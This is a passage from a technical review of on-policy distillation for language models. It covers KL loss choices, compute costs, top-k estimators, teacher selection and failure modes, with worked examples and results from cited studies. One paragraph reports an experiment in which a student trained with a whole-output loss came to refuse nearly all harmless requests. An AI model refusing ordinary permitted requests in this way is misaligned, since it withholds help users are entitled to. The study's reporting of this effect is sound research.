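OPD did better on all six tests with a tenth of the GPU-hours. This is a strong result for developers who already have a better model to use as the teacher. For anyone else, the comparison would have to include the compute needed to train the teacher, and good reasoning teachers are often trained with reinforcement learning themselves.

The result is weaker evidence about on-policy data itself, because the student wrote the training text in both arms. The arms differed in their feedback, which was a probability for every token in one and a reward for the answer in the other. The table also has no arm that continued the off-policy distillation for another 1,800 GPU-hours. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* points out that only OPD raised the scores in brackets, which might mean that the student learned to solve new kinds of problem. But each AIME has 30 problems,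 so the increase is one more solved problem on each year's exam.

In October 2025, Thinking Machines replicated the recipe, and its model reached 70% on AIME 2024, according to McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*. The article also gives a figure of 1,800 GPU-hours, but that figure is Qwen's and shouldn't count as a second measurement. The article estimates the saving as a factor of 30 in its headline and roughly a factor of 10 in its text, which shows how much such estimates depend on the baseline and on which costs they include. The accuracy result is more useful because it shows that the recipe works outside the company that developed it.

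### Small models, merged specialists and shorter reasoning

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all report substantial gains from OPD. Song and Zheng cite DeepSeek-V4 in their survey as an example of the engineering that makes teacher scoring practical.

Qwen3's developers used the method to pass the abilities of large models to small ones. The method can also combine several specialists in one model. The developer trains separate models for, say, mathematics, coding and tool use. A single student then answers prompts from these fields, and for each prompt the matching specialist supplies the probabilities. The developer doesn't need a reward that puts a proof and a working program on the same scale, and different teams can train the specialists at the same time. According to Wang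 and colleagues, KAT-Coder-V2 merges five coding specialists in this way, and its successor extends the approach to tasks that involve an entire code repository. Song and Zheng caution that a student of several good specialists doesn't automatically keep all their strengths, because the developer still has to decide which teacher to use and how much training each ability gets.

OPD can also change how a model works without making it more capable. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an implementation in Miles, an open training framework, that runs alone or with reinforcement learning. In a first experiment on one machine with eight GPUs, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that reasoned more briefly taught the original model to do the same. The student performed as well as before, although the training did not reward correct answers or brevity.

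### What the computation costs

As a rule of thumb, running a model over text takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a training update takes six. These figures leave out the extra computation for attention over long texts. An example run might have an 8B student, a 32B teacher, and 4,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each, or 16 million tokens in total.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
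|---|---|---|
| The student writes the answers | 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶) | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| The teacher scores them | 2 × (32 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶) | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| The student learns from the scores | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶) | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Teacher scoring takes half of the operations, and writing the answers takes only an eighth. SFT on 16 million new tokens from the same teacher would need almost as many operations as OPD, 1.8 × 10¹⁸, because generating text takes the teacher as many operations as scoring it. SFT needs fewer operations mainly because it can reuse the text. Five epochs on the stored answers would take 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, while OPD on five times as much student text would take 10.2 × 10¹⁸. If someone else has already published a suitable dataset, SFT needs even fewer.

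Generating the student's answers takes the least computation of any step in the table, but it is often the slowest. The student writes one token at a time, while the teacher scores all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. For each new token, the hardware must read the student's weights from memory again, about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. If 32 answers are in progress at once, each read produces 32 tokens. Scoring the same 32 answers in one batch requires reading the teacher's 64 GB of weights only once for all 128,000 tokens. Generation therefore moves about a thousand times as much weight data per token, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for it. Larger batches help until memory runs out. A few very long answers can also delay an entire batch, because the update can't start until they are finished.

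Lin and colleagues describe generation as a major bottleneck. They sped it up by generating answers for several updates at a time, so some answers came from a slightly outdated version of the student. In Agarwal and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, training with answers sampled from the student took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation as training with stored text, with the largest overhead for the largest student. Those answers were short, so the overhead could be larger for long reasoning.

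Moving the teacher's probabilities between machines can be another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full probabilities for 16 million positions come to 2.4 trillion numbers, or nearly 5 TB at two bytes each. Miles avoids most of this traffic by having the teacher return only the probabilities that the loss requires.

### Mid-training and heavily quantised models

Developers have mostly applied OPD late in training, with ready-made prompts. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it during mid-training, when a model continues pre-training on text from one field. A web page about mathematics has no prompt, so they made one by cutting the page where a small helper model's prediction of the next token was very uncertain. The student then continued the text for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scored the continuation. The text before the cut was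 therefore human-written, and only the continuation was on-policy.

The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answered 18.5% of MATH-500 problems correctly before this training and 30.5% afterwards, averaged over 16 attempts. Ordinary next-token training on the same collection of text lowered the score to 1.5%. This drop is weak evidence against ordinary training, because that run used a learning rate ten times higher than the on-policy runs did. The on-policy gain over the untrained student is more informative, but probably not all of it comes from learning new mathematics. The student ended well above its 4B teacher, which scored 21.3%, and a 14B teacher that scored 68.6% did not produce a better student. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by only about 6 points. A simple explanation is that the student learned to complete its answers more consistently in the format the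 automatic check accepts.

Quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision, offers a clearer case for on-policy training. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed four small models to fewer than three bits per weight, after which the models solved no problems on nearly all the generation tests. Distillation on fixed text restored 82% of the original performance on questions with short answers but only 35% on MATH-500. Harder problems also need longer solutions, so this contrast alone doesn't show that the models failed because they were continuing from their own text. Stronger evidence comes from 200 MATH-500 solutions by one compressed 0.6B model, 70% of which ended in a repeating loop, compared with 12% for the uncompressed version.

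Further training on the compressed models' own solutions, usually with the uncompressed original as the teacher, doubled the average share of the original MATH-500 performance that they kept, from 35% to 70%. On HumanEval, that share rose from 66% to 91%. For the 0.6B model, loops fell from 70% to 17%. This training also rewarded correct answers, so the gains can't all be attributed to distillation, but the same number of additional updates on fixed text recovered much less. Quantisation slightly changes every prediction, and each affected token becomes part of the next prefix. Unlike stored solutions, the student's own rollouts show it where these small changes lead.

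## Choosing the loss at each token

Once the developer has decided who writes the text, there is still the question of how to compare the two models' probabilities at each prefix. The usual choices are forward KL and reverse KL. With *v* running over every token in the vocabulary, they are

$$D_F = \sum_{v} \pi_T(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad D_R = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

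Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Both are zero only when the teacher and student assign the same probability to every token.

The usual pairing of teacher text with forward KL and student text with reverse KL comes from KL over whole outputs. An output's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the teacher's text gives the first line below, and averaging it over the student's text gives the second:

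$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_S(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_T}\big[D_F \text{ at } y_{<t}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_S}\big[D_R \text{ at } y_{<t}\big]$$

Forward KL on student text equals neither of these, but it is still zero when the student matches the teacher on the prefixes it visits. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the two identities concern the value of the loss, so they are no reason to expect the usual pairings to train better. Ordinary OPD uses only the shortened gradient of the second line anyway.

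The pairing also has a practical cause. If a program estimates the loss from one token per position, it can estimate reverse KL from a student's rollout without further sampling, because the tokens are already samples from the student. Estimating forward KL on the same rollout requires either the teacher's probabilities for many tokens or a new token sampled from the teacher at every position.

### A worked example

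Suppose only three tokens could come next. The teacher finds two of them about equally good, and the student has settled on one.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gradient of forward KL | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Gradient of reverse KL | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

Forward KL is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.05) + 0, or 0.695 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Reverse KL is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.45) + 0, or 0.419 nats. The gradients are with respect to the student's logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. A negative gradient means that training raises the token's score. Piskorz and colleagues derive both:

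$$\frac{\partial D_F}{\partial z_v} = \pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v), \qquad \frac{\partial D_R}{\partial z_v} = \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - D_R\right]$$

Forward KL pushes the neglected second token up three times as hard as reverse KL does. The reverse-KL gradient contains the student's probability for the token as a factor, so it shrinks toward zero as that probability does. If the student gave token 2 a probability of 0.001 and moved the difference to token 1, the forward gradient would be −0.45 and the reverse gradient only −0.007.

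Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is an option with high probability. A student that can't match the teacher will spread its probability over all the teacher's options under forward KL, and concentrate it on some of them under reverse KL. For example, suppose the teacher writes AA or BB 49.5% of the time each, and AB or BA 0.5% each, and the student is too simple for its second token to depend on its first. Forward KL over whole outputs is lowest when the student writes all four equally often, so half its outputs are AB or BA, which the teacher rarely writes. Reverse KL over whole outputs is much lower when the student writes almost only AA than when it writes all four equally often.

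Ordinary OPD doesn't get this benefit, even with reverse KL, because it compares one token at a time. The first token settles at half A and half B, as in the teacher, and training then favors neither letter for the second token. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) cites a proof by Agrawal and colleagues that token-level OPD can end at a worse solution than whole-output reverse KL in a two-step problem where the student can't match the teacher. "Mode-seeking" therefore only partly describes what developers run in practice.

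The gradients also explain why reverse KL depends more than forward KL on which prefixes are used in training. Reverse KL corrects the student strongly where the student assigns high probability to a token and the teacher assigns it low probability, which happens often in the student's own text. In the teacher's text, the more common problem is that the student assigns too little probability to the teacher's next token, which reverse KL corrects only weakly. Forward KL gives a useful correction in both cases.

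A few prefixes can also dominate a reverse-KL update. Each component of the forward-KL gradient lies between −1 and 1, but reverse-KL gradients have no such limit. Piskorz and colleagues show this with a student that is split evenly between two tokens. If the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that token is 1.1, and at one in a million it is 3.5. The gradient grows only logarithmically as the teacher's probability falls, but the measured gradients were still larger and less steady under reverse KL. Removing gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, hurt reverse KL far more than forward KL. When Piskorz and colleagues varied the text from teacher-like to student-like, accuracy changed a great deal under reverse KL but little under forward KL.

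### Full vocabulary, top-k or one token

Both formulas sum over the entire vocabulary, which has 151,646 tokens in Qwen3, so many programs use an estimate instead. The table compares the options for reverse KL on an answer of 8,192 tokens. Bias means the gradient is wrong on average, however many samples the program takes.

| Estimate | Probabilities to store, per model | Noise from sampling one token | Bias |
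|---|---|---|---|
| The sampled token only | 8,192 | High | None |
| The 16 likeliest tokens, rescaled to sum to 1 | 131,072 | None | Leaves out all other tokens |
| The 16 likeliest, plus one total for the rest | 139,264 | None | Treats the rest as a single token |
| The 16 likeliest, plus the sampled token | At most 139,264 | Low | None |
| Full vocabulary | 1.2 billion | None | None |

The sampled-token estimate uses the log-probability ratio of the token that the student sampled. In the worked example, the gradient on token 2 should be −0.13. The estimate is −0.03 when the student samples token 1 (90% of the time), −2.09 when it samples token 2 (5% of the time), and 0 when it samples token 3. The average is correct, but most of it comes from the few draws of token 2. *KL for a KL* (2026) attributes unstable training to this variance.

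Keeping only the most likely tokens removes the noise but can hide the disagreement. The student ranks tokens 2 and 3 equally, so its top two could be tokens 1 and 3, which would leave token 2, the source of the disagreement, out of the loss. After rescaling, the student's probabilities are 0.947 and 0.053, the teacher's are 0.909 and 0.091, and reverse KL drops from 0.419 to 0.010.

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the leftover probability as one extra token, and reports little benefit from raising *k* beyond a moderate value. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this version never overestimates the true KL, and that the shortfall is the leftover probability times the KL within the leftover tokens. If the program keeps token 1 and merges the other two, the estimate is 0.368, which is 0.051 too low. This shortfall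 is the student's leftover probability of 0.1 times a KL of 0.511 within the merged pair. The error in the loss is small, but the update now raises tokens 2 and 3 equally, although token 3's probability was already correct.

Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, compute the contributions of the top *k* tokens exactly and add the sampled-token estimate whenever the student samples a token outside the top *k*. On average, this extra term equals the combined contribution of the tokens outside that set. They trained two Qwen3 students on mathematics with an 8B teacher that averaged 47.7% over seven tests.

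| Average accuracy | 4B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| Sampled token | 40.7% | 24.2% |
| Top 16, rescaled | 40.7% | 24.8% |
| Top 16 plus sampled token | 45.1% | 28.9% |

The ordinary top-16 loss performed hardly better than the single-token loss, so in this experiment its bias roughly cancelled the benefit of reducing noise. Meng and colleagues left out the full-vocabulary loss because of the computing resources it requires, so the comparison doesn't show how much more accuracy a developer would gain by using it.

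The memory needed to compute the exact KL depends partly on the implementation. Each model already computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, but storing all the scores takes memory proportional to batch size times answer length times vocabulary size, according to *OPRD* (2026). *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* describes a program that computes the exact KL without storing them all. It processes the vocabulary in slices, adding each slice's contribution to a running total and then discarding that slice's scores. This works when the training program can run the final layer of both models itself, but it helps less when the teacher runs on another machine and returns only probabilities.

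Truncation may be riskier for forward KL. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B reasoning model on its own text with a 7B teacher. Sampled-token reverse KL raised the model's average score on three mathematics competitions from 41.3% to 46.8%, while forward KL computed over only the teacher's top tokens reduced it to 1.4%. Xing and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias in the truncated loss. Full-vocabulary forward KL on student text has worked well elsewhere, including in experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, though on much shorter answers. The collapse is therefore a reason to be wary of this truncated loss more than of forward KL in general.

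### Several teachers

Forward and reverse KL have the same ideal result when a student has one teacher and is able to copy it, but different results when it has several teachers that disagree. Di and colleagues prove that minimising the average forward KL over whole outputs leads to a weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' distributions, while reverse KL leads to a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. Each teacher's weight for a prompt depends on how often that prompt occurs in that teacher's share of the training. If each prompt is assigned to only one teacher, the two results are the same. But the original student can also count as a teacher when training penalises the student for moving away from its starting point, so the theory can apply even with a single outside teacher.

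If an expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct one of ten possible answers a probability of 99%, and the other teacher gives each answer 10%, the arithmetic mean gives the correct answer 90% and the geometric mean gives it 98%. Di and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why students seem to forget less with on-policy distillation when they go on to learn from teachers in other fields.

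A misleading teacher can reverse the ranking. The arithmetic mean can't fall below the 89% that the expert contributes, but the geometric mean goes to zero if the other teacher's probability for the correct answer does. With these numbers, the geometric mean is worse only when that probability is below about two in a billion. This would be extreme for a single token, but such differences are common between whole answers, whose probabilities are products over many tokens.

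Output length causes another problem. Suppose the expert gives the correct first token a probability of 99% and is then nearly certain of each later token, but gives equal probability to all continuations of the wrong first token. The second teacher, with weight 0.1, again gives equal probability to every output. The geometric mean slightly inflates the probability of unlikely outputs, and many of these begin with the wrong first token. The probability of the correct first token therefore falls as outputs get longer, from 98% at one token to 85% at 40 and below 50% at 68. Under the arithmetic mean, it stays at 94%. This applies to reverse KL over whole outputs, so it is a weaker objection to the token-level loss of ordinary OPD.

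### Which tokens the student learns first

A final target says nothing about the route, and training usually stops before the student arrives. Strauss and colleagues studied the route for a single teacher. They show that the full gradient of whole-output reverse KL is the same as that of token-level reverse KL with an altered teacher:

$$\bar\pi_T(v) \;\propto\; \pi_T(v)\,e^{-K(v)}$$

Here *K*(*v*) is the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's continuations after token *v*. Suppose the teacher gives one token 98% and another 2%, and *K* is 5 nats for the first and zero for the second. The altered teacher then prefers the second token by about three to one. Training pushes the student towards tokens after which it already agrees with the teacher, whether or not the teacher would choose them. The student corrects this only after it has learned the later tokens.

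A refusal is such an opening, because it is short and formulaic. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen3 student on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The 8B teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. With the whole-output loss, the student came to refuse nearly all of them, while token-level losses moved it towards the teacher's rate. The same effect may explain the very short and repetitive outputs that *MiniLLM* had to correct. The effect can also help when the opening on which the models agree leads to a correct solution that is easier for the student. On balance, though, the result is another good reason, besides lower noise, to prefer the shortened gradient of ordinary OPD.

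With token-level losses, the direction of KL affects what the student learns first. Strauss and colleagues prove that with forward KL, the number of steps needed to learn a token the teacher prefers grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the student's initial probability for that token. For reverse KL, they prove a lower bound on the number of steps that grows as a power of 1/*p*, up to a logarithmic factor. But the exponent shrinks as the vocabulary grows and is about 1/13 for Qwen3's vocabulary, so the bound is very weak for a real language model.

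Their experiment is more persuasive. They collected 96 Python functions released after the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and asked for programs that needed them. On training prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the function's name a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL soon brought the student up to the teacher's rate of naming the right function. Reverse KL was far slower, as was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. An equal sum of forward and reverse KL did about as well as forward KL alone. All the losses used the full vocabulary, so a failure to sample the new names can't explain the difference.

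The ranking changed on mathematics problems. Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which could already solve 13% and 23% of MATH500, did as well or better with reverse KL, and its advantage grew as the teacher went from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Reverse KL gave the largest gains to tokens that already had high probability under the student, while forward KL often gave them to unlikely tokens, perhaps steps in arguments that a small student couldn't finish. A developer can tell roughly which case applies by checking the student's probabilities for the teacher's preferred tokens on a sample of prefixes. If many of these probabilities are near zero and the task depends on those tokens, reverse KL alone is a poor choice.

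### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Since the two directions fail in different places, several methods use both. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, began by measuring how much uncertainty a student loses. On AIME problems, 18.5% of the tokens written by a Qwen3-8B teacher came from positions with an entropy of at least 1. After ordinary OPD, the figure for a 1.7B student was 6.8%. Their method keeps sampled-token reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy $H_T$ is above a threshold:

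$$L = L_R + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[H_T > \tau]\,L_F, \qquad \tau = 0.8,\; \alpha = 1$$

The program computes $L_F$ over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. In the worked example, the teacher's entropy is 0.86, just above the threshold, so the average gradient on the neglected token goes from −0.13 to −0.53. The loss stays the same wherever the teacher is confident enough that its entropy falls below the threshold.

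The table gives the improvement over ordinary OPD in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Student | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | +1.16 | +1.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.80 | +5.05 |

The gains in the second column are larger, as expected if the student kept more ways of solving a problem. Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL is unstable when the teacher is uncertain. In a small simulation, the student's most likely token changed 84 times with an uncertain teacher and 7 times with a confident one. This evidence is weaker, because a small change is enough to alter the ranking when several tokens are almost equally likely.

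Xing and colleagues choose the loss for each token the student wrote by comparing the teacher's probability for it, π_T, with the student's, π_S. The token gets reverse KL with probability min(π_T/π_S, 1), and otherwise forward KL over the teacher's top tokens. In the worked example, token 1 would get reverse KL 56% of the time and token 2 always. The full method, which also has the student continue from openings written by the teacher, averaged 49.9%, compared with 46.8% for ordinary OPD. Most of the gain came from using forward KL on tokens that the teacher considered much less likely than the student did, even though forward KL had ruined the student when used alone. This change without the teacher's openings averaged 49.0%.

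### Mixing hard and soft labels

Even on teacher text with forward KL, one choice remains. The target can be the token that the teacher wrote (a hard label) or its probabilities for all tokens (soft labels). Soft labels contain more information, so one would expect them to win. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, found that a weighted sum did better than either:

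$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{hard}}$$

With a 7B Qwen2.5 teacher and a 3B student, the average over four reasoning and knowledge tests was 52.5 for hard labels, 51.9 for soft labels and 53.6 for a fixed mixture. The best variant, which adds a term to the hard loss, reached 55.2. With a 1.5B student on mathematics, the scores were 52.4 for hard labels, 53.5 for soft labels and 55.7 for the mixture. Reverse KL on the same teacher text scored 47.7, which is consistent with its dependence on student prefixes. In the 3B experiment, however, it slightly beat soft-label forward KL.

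The mixture made the student worse at matching the teacher on the teacher's prefixes. Wang and colleagues define exposure bias as the gap between the student's error on those prefixes and its error on its own, and this gap shrank by more than the first error grew. They explain this by dividing prefixes into bridges, where a wrong token ruins what follows, and gardens, where many tokens are acceptable. A token's risk at a given prefix is, by their definition, the extra loss from forcing it there and letting the teacher write the rest. They argue that hard labels concentrate the student on a safe token at a bridge, while soft labels preserve variety in a garden.

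Part of this explanation is doubtful. If the teacher samples its text from the same distribution that supplies the soft labels, hard labels equal soft labels on average. In the worked example, the hard label would be token 2 in 45% of cases, which matches its probability in the soft label. Hard labels can sharpen the student only if the dataset is finite and contains just one choice per prefix, or if the text came from a sharper distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence and point to finite data and limited capacity. They measured lower entropy in students trained on hard labels, so the sharpening is real, but its size should depend on the amount of data and how often training repeats it.

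They also tried setting λ from the teacher's probabilities. One rule sets λ to 1 minus the teacher's highest probability, which gives 0.5 in the worked example. Another divides the teacher's entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an entropy of 0.86 gives a λ of 0.07, so the loss comes almost entirely from hard labels even where the teacher is uncertain. This rule still scored 54.3 in the 3B experiment, which suggests that a small share of soft labels can be enough.

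In the same 3B setting, the fixed mixture did 1.43% better than on-policy distillation, and each training step was 9.7 times faster. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities and a stored dataset can therefore try the mixture as a low-compute baseline before generating rollouts. Wang and colleagues also added hard labels to on-policy distillation, using the teacher's token as the target on the student's prefixes, and found consistent gains over soft labels alone in reasoning and coding.

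## How training on the student's own outputs goes wrong

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch between the text the student trains on and the text it generates, but it makes the teacher score text it would almost never write. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this "reversed exposure bias" in *Backtracking When It Strays* and argue that the teacher's feedback gets worse as the student's text becomes less like the teacher's.

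They report two measurements, with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4B Qwen3 model as the student. On student-written text, the student consistently gave its own tokens more probability than the teacher did. As the outputs got longer, the teacher's predictions after student-written text also moved further from its predictions after teacher-written text. Neither result shows that the teacher's advice is bad. Reverse KL is never negative, so the first result would hold on average for any teacher that differs from the student. The second could also occur when the advice is good, because any two solutions to a problem diverge as they get longer, even if the same teacher wrote both.

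A better test, like the one on MATH500 described earlier, has the teacher complete the student's partial answers. Li and colleagues did this with student rollouts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut at various points. When the teacher took over after the first 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but the gap was only 2 points when it took over after 16,000. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 0.6B student and a 4B teacher. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since no model can change much in a nearly finished answer, and many answers this long had probably gone wrong early.

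The training loss can keep falling after the teacher's feedback stops helping the student. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 students only on competition problems that the students currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations while the KL divergence between student and teacher kept shrinking. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training problems were not concentrated on failures. So training only on the hardest problems is a bad plan, and developers have to track accuracy on held-out problems as well as the loss.

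### Backtracking to an earlier step

Wang, Yan and colleagues propose a method called MOTAB, which lets the student make mistakes but asks the teacher for help only from a point before they began. It builds training examples as follows:

1. The student writes one reasoning step at a time. The teacher scores each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens.
2. The program compares the score with a threshold, $\gamma_0 e^{-\alpha H}$, where *H* is the teacher's entropy. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, so the student has more freedom where several steps would be reasonable.
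3. When a step falls below the threshold, the program looks back for the step with the steepest drop in score, provided that the step before it was above the threshold.
4. The teacher writes a continuation from just before that drop.
5. The training example consists of the student's text, including the mistake, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's continuation.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the four steps of the arithmetic example score 0.9, 0.35 (for "3 × 14 = 52"), 0.4 and 0.25. Only the last step is below the threshold, but the score drops most at the second. The teacher therefore continues from "Do the multiplications first", without seeing the 52, and the student learns to follow its own wrong answer with "However, 3 × 14 = 42".

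With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a 4B student trained with MOTAB scored 34.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 21.3% for SFT on the teacher's outputs. Without the look-back in step 3, it scored 30.8%. That difference of 8 correct answers in 240 attempts is weak evidence by itself, though scores also fell on AIME 2025 and MATH500. The comparison with ordinary OPD is more important, because MOTAB should beat it if the teacher's mismatch is a serious problem. The table gives results for a 1.7B student and an 8B teacher.

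| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher outputs | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| OPD, top-*k* loss | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| MOTAB | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

The two methods are about equal. MOTAB is still useful because it produces ordinary text for SFT, uses less memory in training and works when the two models have different vocabularies. But these results don't show that the teacher's mismatch made OPD much less accurate here.

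### When a stronger teacher fails

The choice of teacher can matter far more. Li and colleagues ran experiments with small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-AI trained the students R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B on R1's solutions. Other groups then trained these two models further with reinforcement learning, producing JustRL-1.5B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, respectively.

| Student | Teacher | Result of OPD |
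|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed more than 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Little or no improvement |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Much larger gains than with R1-Distill-7B |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell back to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell to about the same level |

R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, yet it failed as a teacher where JustRL-1.5B succeeded. In the last two rows, JustRL-1.5B is the student. When it learned from its own earlier checkpoint, it lost everything that reinforcement learning had added, as one would expect from a student that copies its teacher. It lost just as much when it learned from the 7B model, even though that model is better at mathematics than the student was. Li and colleagues conclude that the two R1-Distill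 models give nearly the same next-token probabilities on text written by the student. The larger model scores higher because of what it does on its own text, which the student never sees in OPD.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that the teacher should reason in a similar way to the student and should have learned something that the student's training did not include. They have a measure for the first condition, described below, but none for the second, so saying that a teacher has "new knowledge" is partly another way of saying that it helped the student. Developers can still use the second condition as a rule of thumb for choosing a teacher. A larger model trained with the same recipe as the student is a doubtful choice, while a model related to the student that has since had reinforcement learning is a promising one.

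A stronger teacher can still produce a better student, even if the student scores lower early in training. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, a 4B Qwen3 student averaged 52.0 after 10 training steps with a 30B teacher and 54.0 with a 4B teacher. By the end of training, it averaged 55.3 with the 30B teacher and 54.3 with the 4B teacher, so choosing a teacher based on the early scores would have led to a lower final score.

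Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found a more complete failure. They distilled four teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the strongest, a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning, was the worst. Its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. A 1.7B model that had also been through reinforcement learning produced the best student. To explain this, they measured whether the teacher favours the student's correct answers. With $\bar r(y)$ as the average over an answer's tokens of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$, their "informativeness" is

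$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}[\bar r(y) \mid y \text{ correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar r(y) \mid y \text{ wrong}]$$

For the failing teacher, *I* was negative throughout, so on average the teacher scored wrong answers above right ones. A developer can calculate *I* before training from a few hundred student rollouts. A negative value is a good reason to look for another teacher, but it isn't decisive, because *I* also started negative for the best teacher and rose during training.

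A positive value is less reassuring. Li and colleagues tested how often the same average score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It did so 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B, the teacher that failed, and 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that succeeded. The 7B teacher's individual corrections were large but the overall gradient was small, so they suggest that its corrections at different tokens pull in different directions and partly cancel. They did not test this explanation.

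### Discarding answers the teacher misjudges

If the problems have checkable answers, the check can also be used to filter the teacher's advice. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) discard right answers for which $\bar r(y)$ is negative and wrong answers for which it is positive, then train on the rest as usual. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, a 4B student scored 45.9% with this method, compared with 40.7% with ordinary OPD, and an 8B student scored 49.4%, compared with 44.3%. Uni-OPD, another method that uses the same checks, gained only about 1 point for each student, so access to the right answers doesn't explain the whole improvement.

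Student-written answers score below zero on average, so the filter is likely to drop a right answer with a typical score and keep a wrong one. Setting the threshold at the batch average might work better, but Gan and colleagues did not report testing this. The filter adds no teacher or student computation, so it is a sensible first thing to try in mathematics and coding.

### The overlap ratio

Li and colleagues' measure of similarity between student and teacher is the overlap ratio. At each position *t* of a student rollout, let $S_t$ be the student's *k* likeliest next tokens and $T_t$ the teacher's. Then

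$$\text{overlap ratio} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|S_t \cap T_t|}{k}\right]$$

For example, with *k* = 4 and the prefix "3 × 14 =", the student's four most likely tokens might be 52, 42, 32 and 44, and the teacher's 42, 52, 43 and 41. The lists share two tokens, so the ratio at this position is 0.5. If they share three at the next position, the ratio there is 0.75, and the average over both positions is 0.625.

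With *k* = 16, the ratio rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful run with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, but barely changed in the failing run with R1-Distill-7B. Training only on the shared tokens worked almost as well as training on the student's 16 most likely tokens. Training only on the tokens that appeared in just one list was clearly worse.

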